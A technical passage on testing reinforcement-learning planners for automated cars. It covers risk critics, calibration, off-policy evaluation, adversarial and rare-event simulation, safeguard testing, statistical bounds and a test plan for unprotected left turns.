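Planning alone was no better than imitation. Adding the risk penalty cut pedestrian collisions by 38% without the car getting stuck more often, which is the clearest evidence in the experiment for estimating danger separately from reward. The change in vehicle collisions was within the variation between runs.

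In the next version, the planner drove for another million steps and kept correcting its predictions of traffic, reward and risk. Correcting only the traffic predictions helped much less, and pedestrian collisions did not fall. The benefit was limited to towns where the planner had practised, and the driving score did not improve in two others.

The extra data, which contained pedestrians stepping into the car's path, made collisions rarer but left the car stuck more often, so the improvement in the overall score was within the margin of error.

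A comparison with DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned model of the world, complicates the case for a separate risk estimate. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on the same data as SAFER, but without the expert's labels. It scored 0.82 to SAFER's 0.80, which is not a significant difference, and hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km to SAFER's 5.5. The risk penalty improved SAFER, but DreamerV3 avoided pedestrians better without one. The staged failures in that data may therefore matter more than how the planner uses them.

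#### Results in MetaDrive

The planner was tested in the MetaDrive simulator on 100 scenarios from Waymo recordings, first with the original traffic and then with an added vehicle that tried to cross the car's path. The table compares SAFER with CurricuVLM, a method that trains on scenarios chosen to challenge the current policy.

| Planner | Reward, ordinary | Crashes, ordinary (%) | Reward, dangerous | Crashes, dangerous (%) |
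|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43.3 | 18.3 | 38.4 | 30.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 46.3 | 19.4 | 39.4 | 44.3 |
| CurricuVLM | 52.3 | 16.0 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| SAFER | 53.4 | 18.6 | 49.0 | 31.4 |

SAFER earned the highest reward and drove the furthest along its routes, but it crashed more often than CurricuVLM in both tests. Qu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation here, so these results do not show what the risk penalty contributed.

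#### The collisions that the risk estimate missed

SAFER's risk estimate detected nearly all recorded collisions, but these came from the training data, so it may do worse on new ones. From one second before impact, it gave at least 95% of them a probability above 0.5, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from safe driving.

Qu and colleagues repeated the test on 68 collisions that the final planner had caused. The estimate rose above 0.5 in the last 1.6 seconds before only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The median estimate stayed below 0.02 until impact.

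The planner's own choices probably explain much of this. It avoids sequences with a high estimated risk, so the remaining collisions are mostly ones the estimate missed. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, because the planner tends to choose actions whose danger it underestimates. The estimate was still somewhat informative, since it tended to be higher before collisions than in safe driving, but a risk limit of 0.5 would have stopped almost none of these crashes.

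### Few collisions and no permitted action

A safety critic learns from the same scarce collisions as an ordinary critic. After 100 turns at the unclear gap without a collision, it estimates the risk as zero, so turning passes any risk limit. A planner that applied its 0.5% limit to the 95% upper bound on the risk, 2.95%, would block the turn. CIMRL and SAFER use simulators to generate more collisions to learn from, which works as long as the simulated drivers make realistic mistakes.

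The limit must also be very low, because a car makes many decisions. If every turn carried a 0.5% risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision in 100 turns would be 39%. At 0.1% per turn, it would still be almost 10%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, which is far too low for a critic to measure from its own recorded crashes. Fixed rules avoid this problem, but they need correct positions and speeds, and they cover only behaviour that fits their assumptions.

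A low limit makes it more likely that no action will pass. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their barriers can require more braking or steering than the car can produce. SAFER's penalty never excludes an action, so it always has one to choose, but it may choose a dangerous one. CIMRL's recovery policy looks for the least dangerous trajectory, but its estimates are likely to be poor in such rare states.

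Suppose the car is halfway across the oncoming lane when an approaching driver speeds up. Stopping has a 30% risk of a collision, reversing has 20% and accelerating clear of the lane has 5%. All three are far above a limit of 0.5%, so the filter permits none of them. If it always brakes in that case, it picks the most dangerous of the three. If it instead picks the action with the lowest risk according to a good safety critic, the car accelerates.

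## Checking a value-based planner

A filter that always brakes when it has rejected every action can pick the most dangerous option, and engineers need to find such faults before the car drives in traffic. They have to check separately whether the critic's values are accurate, whether the car drives safely, and whether the safeguard acts when it should, because a planner can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

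In the left turn with the clear gap five periods away, every value was exact, but the car still took a risky turn because the reward penalized delay too heavily. If a critic overrates every action by 20 points, the car drives as before because the order of the actions stays the same. But a safeguard that brakes whenever the best value falls below zero will then hardly ever act. A safeguard can also detect every bad estimate and still make the car drive badly, if it stops the car halfway across the junction each time.

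### Comparing values with measured returns

In a simulator, a tester can check Q(s, a) by putting the car in state s, making it take action a, letting the policy drive from there and adding up the discounted rewards. Averaging the totals from many runs that start in the same state gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value.

*Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) cautions that such averages can vary a lot. At the unclear gap, the average for turning still has a standard error of 5.1 after 100 runs. That is larger than the true difference of 3.59 between turning and waiting, so the tester needs thousands of runs.

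When testing a critic, the policy that drives after the first action must be the one the critic's values are based on. UBRL's critics, for example, estimate values for the case where the baseline takes over, so a test that lets the learned policy continue would make correct estimates look wrong.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for DCP's lower bound. The bound was below the measured return in their simulated cases and close to it in typical ones, so it was not too low everywhere. But measured returns can miss rare collisions too. If a case has a 2% collision risk per run, there is a 36% chance of seeing no collision in the 50 runs used in their safety test. The measured return would then be about 10 points too high, and a bound that was several points too high could still pass the comparison.

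Because of the optimizer's curse, the tester should also check the chosen actions separately from the rest.

For choosing actions, the order of the values matters more than their size. ADV-0, a method that trains driving policies against a hostile vehicle, uses a quick formula to predict how badly the policy will do against each possible attack. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares the formula's rankings with 12,800 full simulations. The formula put 80% of pairs of attacks in the right order, and the attack that was worst in simulation was among the formula's top four 84% of the time. The attacks it chose left the car with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the attacks chosen by simulation. A tester can calculate the same three figures for a critic. The difference in return is the most useful, because it measures how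 much the ranking errors affect the return.

#### Calibration by type of situation

An estimate is calibrated if it matches the measured returns on average. An overall average can hide large errors in rare situations, as in this invented example.

| Situation | Decisions | Average estimate for turning | Average measured return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | 9,900 | 9.44 | 9.49 | −0.05 |
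| Unclear gap | 100 | 10 | 4.9 | +5.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 9.45 | 9.44 | Less than 0.01 |

The critic looks almost perfect overall, but it would make the car turn at every unclear gap. The tester should therefore report the error for each type of situation, and define the types before seeing the results. The definitions should use only what the car could observe when it decided. If the tester groups drives by whether they ended in a collision, even a perfect critic will seem to overrate every drive in the collision group.

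To check a safety critic, the tester groups decisions by predicted risk. About 1% of the decisions with a predicted risk of about 1% should end in a collision.

### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses drives recorded from a different policy, or from a human, to estimate how well a policy would perform. This avoids the simulator's artificial traffic. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) lists three main approaches: relying on a fitted model, reweighting the logged data, and a "doubly robust" combination of the two.

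Suppose a log has 1,000 records of unclear gaps. The drivers turned in 100 of them, with one collision, and waited in the rest. We want the value of a policy that always turns. Reweighting multiplies each return by

w = π(a|s) / π_log(a|s)

the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old one's. Here w is 10 for each turn and 0 for each wait, so the estimate is

(99 × 10 × 10 − 1 × 10 × 500) / 1,000 = 4.9

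The doubly robust method uses the log to correct the critic's value. If the critic values turning at 10, the 99 completed turns need no correction. The collision was 510 points worse than predicted, so the correction is −10 × 510/1,000 = −5.1, and the estimate is again 4.9. For a single decision, this method is right on average if either the critic or the weights are right. If the log has no collision, both methods give 10.

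Reweighting multiplies together the ratios for every decision in a drive. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action at each step, and the recorded driver took that action 90% of the time. Over 50 decisions, or ten seconds at DriveRL's rate, about 1 in 194 recorded drives (0.9^50) matches the new policy throughout. Each of those drives gets a weight of 194, and the rest get zero. Over 100 decisions, the share falls to about 1 in 38,000.

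*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon" and shows that it occurs even in very simple problems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that the variance grows exponentially even when the recorded actions were completely random, although such data should contain the information needed to evaluate any policy.

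A common remedy is to cap the weights. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that this accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. The bias can be large. Capping the weights of 194 at 10 shrinks the estimate to about a twentieth of its correct size. Even without a cap, reweighting is unbiased only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes.

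The variance of the doubly robust method also tends to grow exponentially with the number of decisions unless the data include the full state, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). At a left turn, the data don't include the oncoming driver's intention. They also lack the probabilities of the human drivers' actions, so the tester has to estimate them. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for a policy that changes one decision per junction, such as whether to accept the first gap, and otherwise drives as the recorded drivers did.

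### Testing the driving itself

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next. The alternative is to measure how closely the planner predicts the human's recorded trajectory, but Hallgarten and colleagues note that this is a poor guide to how well the planner drives.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test for any automated car. One part resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills. Each skill has dozens of cases, graded by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. The tester runs every case three times, and a single collision means failure.

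*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the test to the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe, which passed six of the 14 skills in simulation. It failed the unprotected left turn, with collisions in 2.6% of runs. In two-thirds of the runs, its approach to the conflict was in the most cautious category, so a tester who looked only at its typical behaviour would have called it too timid.

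Passing every case of a skill is supposed to certify the skill with 95% confidence, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. This assumption is doubtful for a planner that picks the candidate with the highest value, because a small change in the oncoming car's speed can change which candidate that is.

#### Adversarial tests

An adversarial test searches for traffic that makes the planner fail. In ADV-0, a generator proposes several paths for another vehicle, and the program picks path k with a probability proportional to

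exp(−J_k/τ)

where J_k is the driving policy's estimated return against that path. A small τ nearly always selects the worst path, and a large one makes the choice almost random. The program then trains the generator to favour damaging paths, with a penalty for departing too far from normal traffic. After that, the driving policy trains against the new attacks, and the cycle repeats. Because the attacks aim at the return and not only at collisions, they also find scenes in which the car stalls at a junction.

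The tests used Waymo recordings in the MetaDrive simulator. A driving policy trained with PPO crashed in 16.8% of scenes with the recorded traffic and in 40.7% with ADV-0's attacks. A cruder attacker raised the crash rate to 69.6%, but a higher rate doesn't make a better test if the car couldn't have avoided the crashes.

The next table shows crash rates after training against different kinds of traffic. CAT, SAGE and the heuristic are other attack methods. Each figure is an average over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each.

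| Training | Recorded traffic (%) | ADV-0 attacks (%) | CAT attacks (%) | SAGE attacks (%) | Heuristic attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Heuristic | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0, generator not trained | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

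Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every column, including against three attackers they had not trained with. The advantage over training on recorded traffic is clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the smallest differences between attack methods are not. ADV-0 also helped two planners that had learned by imitation. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3%, and SMART's fell from 39.6% to 30.5%. All these rates are still far too high for a real car.

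The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

real return ≥ return against the attacker − (√2 γV_max/(1 − γ)) √D

Here V_max is the largest possible value and D measures how far the attacker departs from normal traffic. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the bound subtracts 14 times V_max, so it guarantees nothing, and the evidence for ADV-0 is its test results.

The paper suggests, as future work, using a Q-network to estimate the returns that guide the attacks. A tester should not use the planner's own critic for this. If the critic overrates a dangerous turn, it will also rate as harmless the attack that exposes the danger, and the search will skip that attack.

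Adversarial crash rates do not measure how often a car would crash on the road, because the attacker controls the traffic. The attacks can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that simulated dangerous scenes often leave out the emergency responses, such as braking or swerving, that real drivers make before a crash.

#### Rare-event sampling

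Rare-event sampling makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then corrects for it, as Frank and colleagues did when training value estimates. If P(x) is the probability of a drive x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the crash rate is approximately

(1/n) Σ W(x) · 1[crash in x], where W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to drive dangerously. These vehicles drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. To make this learnable, the team dropped all the uncritical moments from the training data, which removed 99.3% of the steps in one experiment.

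On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about 0.3% of the 400-metre drives. After reweighting, the crash rate matched the 1.58 crashes per ten million drives the team had measured in normal traffic. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million on the motorway, and 3,760 instead of 8.9 million at a simulated roundabout.

Several of the same researchers used this method for the other part of the 2026 test. They estimated from about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban course that Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. For example, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck when a vehicle edged into a small roundabout. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

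The reweighted rate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but the researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, so the agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the test did not cover perception.

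Value-based planners pose a further problem because Liu and colleagues identify critical moments using a model of human driving instead of the tested car. A planner's critic may overrate an action that no human would take, in a scene classed as harmless under that model. The sampler then does not make that scene more frequent, so a crash there keeps a weight near 1. In the motorway experiment, the average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000, so one crash of this kind would count as much as about 20,000 average ones.

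The weights also depend on local traffic. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead measures how much of the space of possible scenes is dangerous, regardless of how often each scene occurs. The results are easier to transfer between cities, but they no longer give a crash rate.

### Testing the safeguard

A tester can evaluate a safeguard by simulating each scene twice with the same random events, once with the safeguard on and once with it off. The following numbers are invented and cover 10,000 left turns.

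| With the safeguard on | Collision with it off | No collision with it off |
|---|---|---|
| It acts, and no collision follows | 45 | 300 |
| It acts, and a collision follows | 5 | 2 |
| It does not act | 10 | 9,638 |

The safeguard missed 10 of the 60 dangerous turns, or 17%, and gave a false alarm in 3% of the other turns. It reduced collisions from 60 to 17 but caused two new ones, which a comparison of the totals would not show.

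Such a test should use collisions caused by the finished planner. SAFER's risk estimate detected nearly all the collisions in its training data, but very few of those the planner later caused. The same can happen to any safeguard that uses the same estimates as the planner. Other designs keep the safety check separate. The one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) tries actions in order from highest Q-value to lowest and takes the first that meets a safety condition. The critic's errors then cannot make an unsafe action pass, so the tester can concentrate on the condition.

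A safeguard against unfamiliar situations needs to be tested on situations that its developers deliberately withheld from both the training data and the data they use to set thresholds.

Hallgarten and colleagues trained their planners only on ordinary nuPlan driving, then tested them on altered scenes. They made pedestrians step out as the car approached, so that the car always had a chance to react, and made some drivers yield only after the car had fully entered their lane. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, two rule-based planners, IDM and PDM-Closed, avoided all collisions but never completed the change. A safeguard that always keeps the car in its lane would get the same collision score, so the test must also count completed manoeuvres.

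Withheld situations should include some that look ordinary, such as traffic in which fewer drivers yield. If collisions rise but the alarm doesn't go off, the alarm has a limitation that changing its threshold won't fix.

### What a test without collisions shows

Even if a planner has no collisions in n test runs, its collision risk per run may not be zero. The 95% upper limit on that risk is about 3/n for large n, calculated in the same way as for the logged turns at the unclear gap.

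| Runs without a collision | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

DCP drove each of its 300 cases 50 times without a collision. For any one case, this puts the upper limit on the collision rate at 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Pooling all 15,000 runs lowers the limit to 0.02%, but only for the average over that mix of cases. If the 300 cases are a random sample of left turns, up to 1% of all left turns could still be of a kind in which DCP crashes every time. Running 15,000 different cases once each would reveal more about new situations than running 300 cases 50 times each.

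The calculation also assumes that the team tests one version. If the team tests 20 versions that each have a 5.8% collision risk, at least one will probably pass 50 runs by luck.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road mileage. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, it must drive

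3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety for deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. Crashes of all kinds are more frequent. At the Michigan rate of three per million miles, the same calculation gives one million miles without a crash.

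Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this kind of inference assumes neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining the critic can change how it ranks actions in any state, so miles driven with the old critic are weaker evidence about the new one.

### What mathematical guarantees can cover

Formal verification can prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a range, including inputs that no test tried. Suppose x is the distance to the oncoming car in metres, v is its speed in metres per second, and a tiny network computes

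Q(turn) − Q(wait) = 0.5 · max(0, x − 3v) − 4

If x is between 20 and 40 and v is between 12 and 15, then x − 3v is at most 4. The difference is then at most −2, so the planner waits in every state in this range. If v can be as low as 10, the difference can reach +1, and the verifier returns a state that breaks the rule, a car 40 metres away at 10 m/s.

Each unit of the form max(0, z) can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n combinations, although a good verifier can rule out most of these without checking each one. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Like critics, these networks score each possible manoeuvre, but each had only 300 such units. Later tools can check much larger networks, mainly for small changes around one input.

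A proof about the network does not show that waiting is the right decision or that perception has measured x and v correctly. Proving that the car avoids collisions over a whole turn also requires a model of how the car and the other drivers move. Many projects therefore verify the action instead of the network. *Graph Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision-Making Technology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Q-learning planner with a formal check that restricts it to safe actions. The planner reached a high speed with almost no collisions. Such a check works for a Q-network of any size, but it still depends on assumptions about other drivers.

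Conformal prediction turns past errors into a lower bound and works with a network of any size. The tester collects n new drives and calculates how far each estimate exceeded the actual return. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, the margin c is the k-th smallest of these errors, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The bound for the next drive is the estimate minus c. The proof assumes only that the next drive comes from the same conditions as the n test drives, so that any order of the n + 1 drives is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the critic. A 95% bound requires at least 19 test drives, and a 99.9% bound requires at least 999.

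The bound applies to the return of one drive, not to the expected return. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the expected return of the left turn as 4.9, and 10 of 1,000 test turns end in a collision. A completed turn returns 10 and a collision returns −500, so the errors, predicted minus actual return, are −5.1 and 504.9. The 95% bound uses the 951st smallest error, which belongs to a completed turn, so the bound is 10. The 99.5% bound uses the 996th, which belongs to a collision, so the bound is −500. Both bounds are valid, but the 95% bound does not reflect the 1% collision risk.

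The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A 95% bound can fail in every rare situation if those make up less than 5% of drives, so each type of situation needs its own test drives. These drives must use the actions the planner chooses, because a planner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Successive frames of one drive are too similar to count as separate tests. The guarantee no longer holds if the car moves to a city where fewer drivers yield.

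### Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Company documents describe planners with learned scorers, such as DriveRL, RAD-2 and CIMRL, on real vehicles, but contain little information about how much the scorers contribute to safety. Reinforcement learning can also train a driving policy that runs in the car without a critic. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, an article by the researcher kashyap7x, describes World Engine, which uses generated dangerous scenes to improve an imitation policy. The policy drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a human taking over. By the zero-failure rule, the 95% upper limit on its intervention rate is about one per 67 kilometres. The article presents models that learn values along with traffic dynamics as a future direction.

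Larger fleets provide far more mileage. According to Liu and colleagues, Waymo offered public robotaxi rides in ten US cities by early 2026. They also note that Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published outlines of their safety testing, but that companies' detailed protocols are largely inaccessible. Fleet data can show how often a whole vehicle crashes on particular roads, but cannot separate the critic's effect from that of the sensors, rules and other software.

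To measure that effect, a company would have to run otherwise identical cars with and without the critic. If the critic halved the crash rate from 3 to 1.5 per million miles, the company would need to drive about 16 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation.

Checking calibration takes much less driving. If the car records its estimates of return, engineers can compare them with the returns that followed. But this comparison covers only the actions the car took, so engineers cannot tell from the log whether a rejected turn would have been safe. Missed alarms also take longer to find in road data than false alarms, because they usually become visible only after a near miss or a crash.

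Track tests can recreate dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 against a dummy vehicle turning left across its path and a dummy child stepping into the road, and the car passed all ten cases. This is useful evidence about a complete car, including its perception, but even if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate.

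### A test plan for the left turn

Suppose a team wants to know whether a planner is ready for supervised driving on public roads. The planner chooses among turning, creeping forward and waiting, and stops behind the line when its critics disagree. The limits below are examples.

1. Before testing, the team freezes the software and writes down its requirements. The collision risk must be below 0.1% per turn, the car must complete at least 95% of turns within a minute, and the safeguard must catch at least 95% of dangerous decisions.
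2. The team defines the types of situation by oncoming speed, gap length, visibility and kind of vehicle. It withholds three conditions from training and from the setting of thresholds: traffic at 25 m/s, an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and a fall in the share of yielding drivers from 50% to 20%.
3. To check the values, the team runs each action 10,000 times in representative states of each type and lets the planner continue. The standard error for turning is then about 0.5. The planner fails if it prefers turning where the measured returns clearly favour waiting, even if its average error over all types is small.
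4. To check the driving, the team draws 3,000 different left turns at random from a realistic mix and runs each once. No collision gives an upper limit of 0.1%. If there is one collision, the team needs about 4,740 turns in total for the same limit, and it must have planned for this extension in advance.
5. An adversarial search then looks for failures that the random sample missed. The team counts a failure only if some available action would have avoided it. Rare-event sampling with reweighting estimates how often such failures would occur in normal traffic.
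6. To check the safeguard, the team runs dangerous scenes with it on and off. Catching 59 out of 59 independent dangerous decisions shows, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of them. The team repeats this for each withheld condition and counts the collisions that the safeguard causes, especially when the alarm comes after the car has crossed the line.
7. On a test track, the complete car faces dummy vehicles, with real sensors and brakes. The team compares stopping distances and perception errors with those in the simulator, and repeats steps 3 to 6 if they differ.
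8. On public roads, the planner first runs without controlling the car, while a human drives. The team checks how often the alarm goes off and whether the critic's predictions for the human's own actions match what followed. After that, the planner drives with a trained supervisor.

Passing would not justify driving without a supervisor. A car that makes one such turn per mile, with a 0.1% risk of crashing each time, would crash about 300 times as often as the average Michigan driver. To show that the car matches the human rate, the team would need about a million turns without a crash, most of them in simulation, and better evidence that simulated drivers behave like real ones. If the team retrains the critic during this process, it would have to restart from step 3 with new withheld situations, because it has already seen the results for the old ones.
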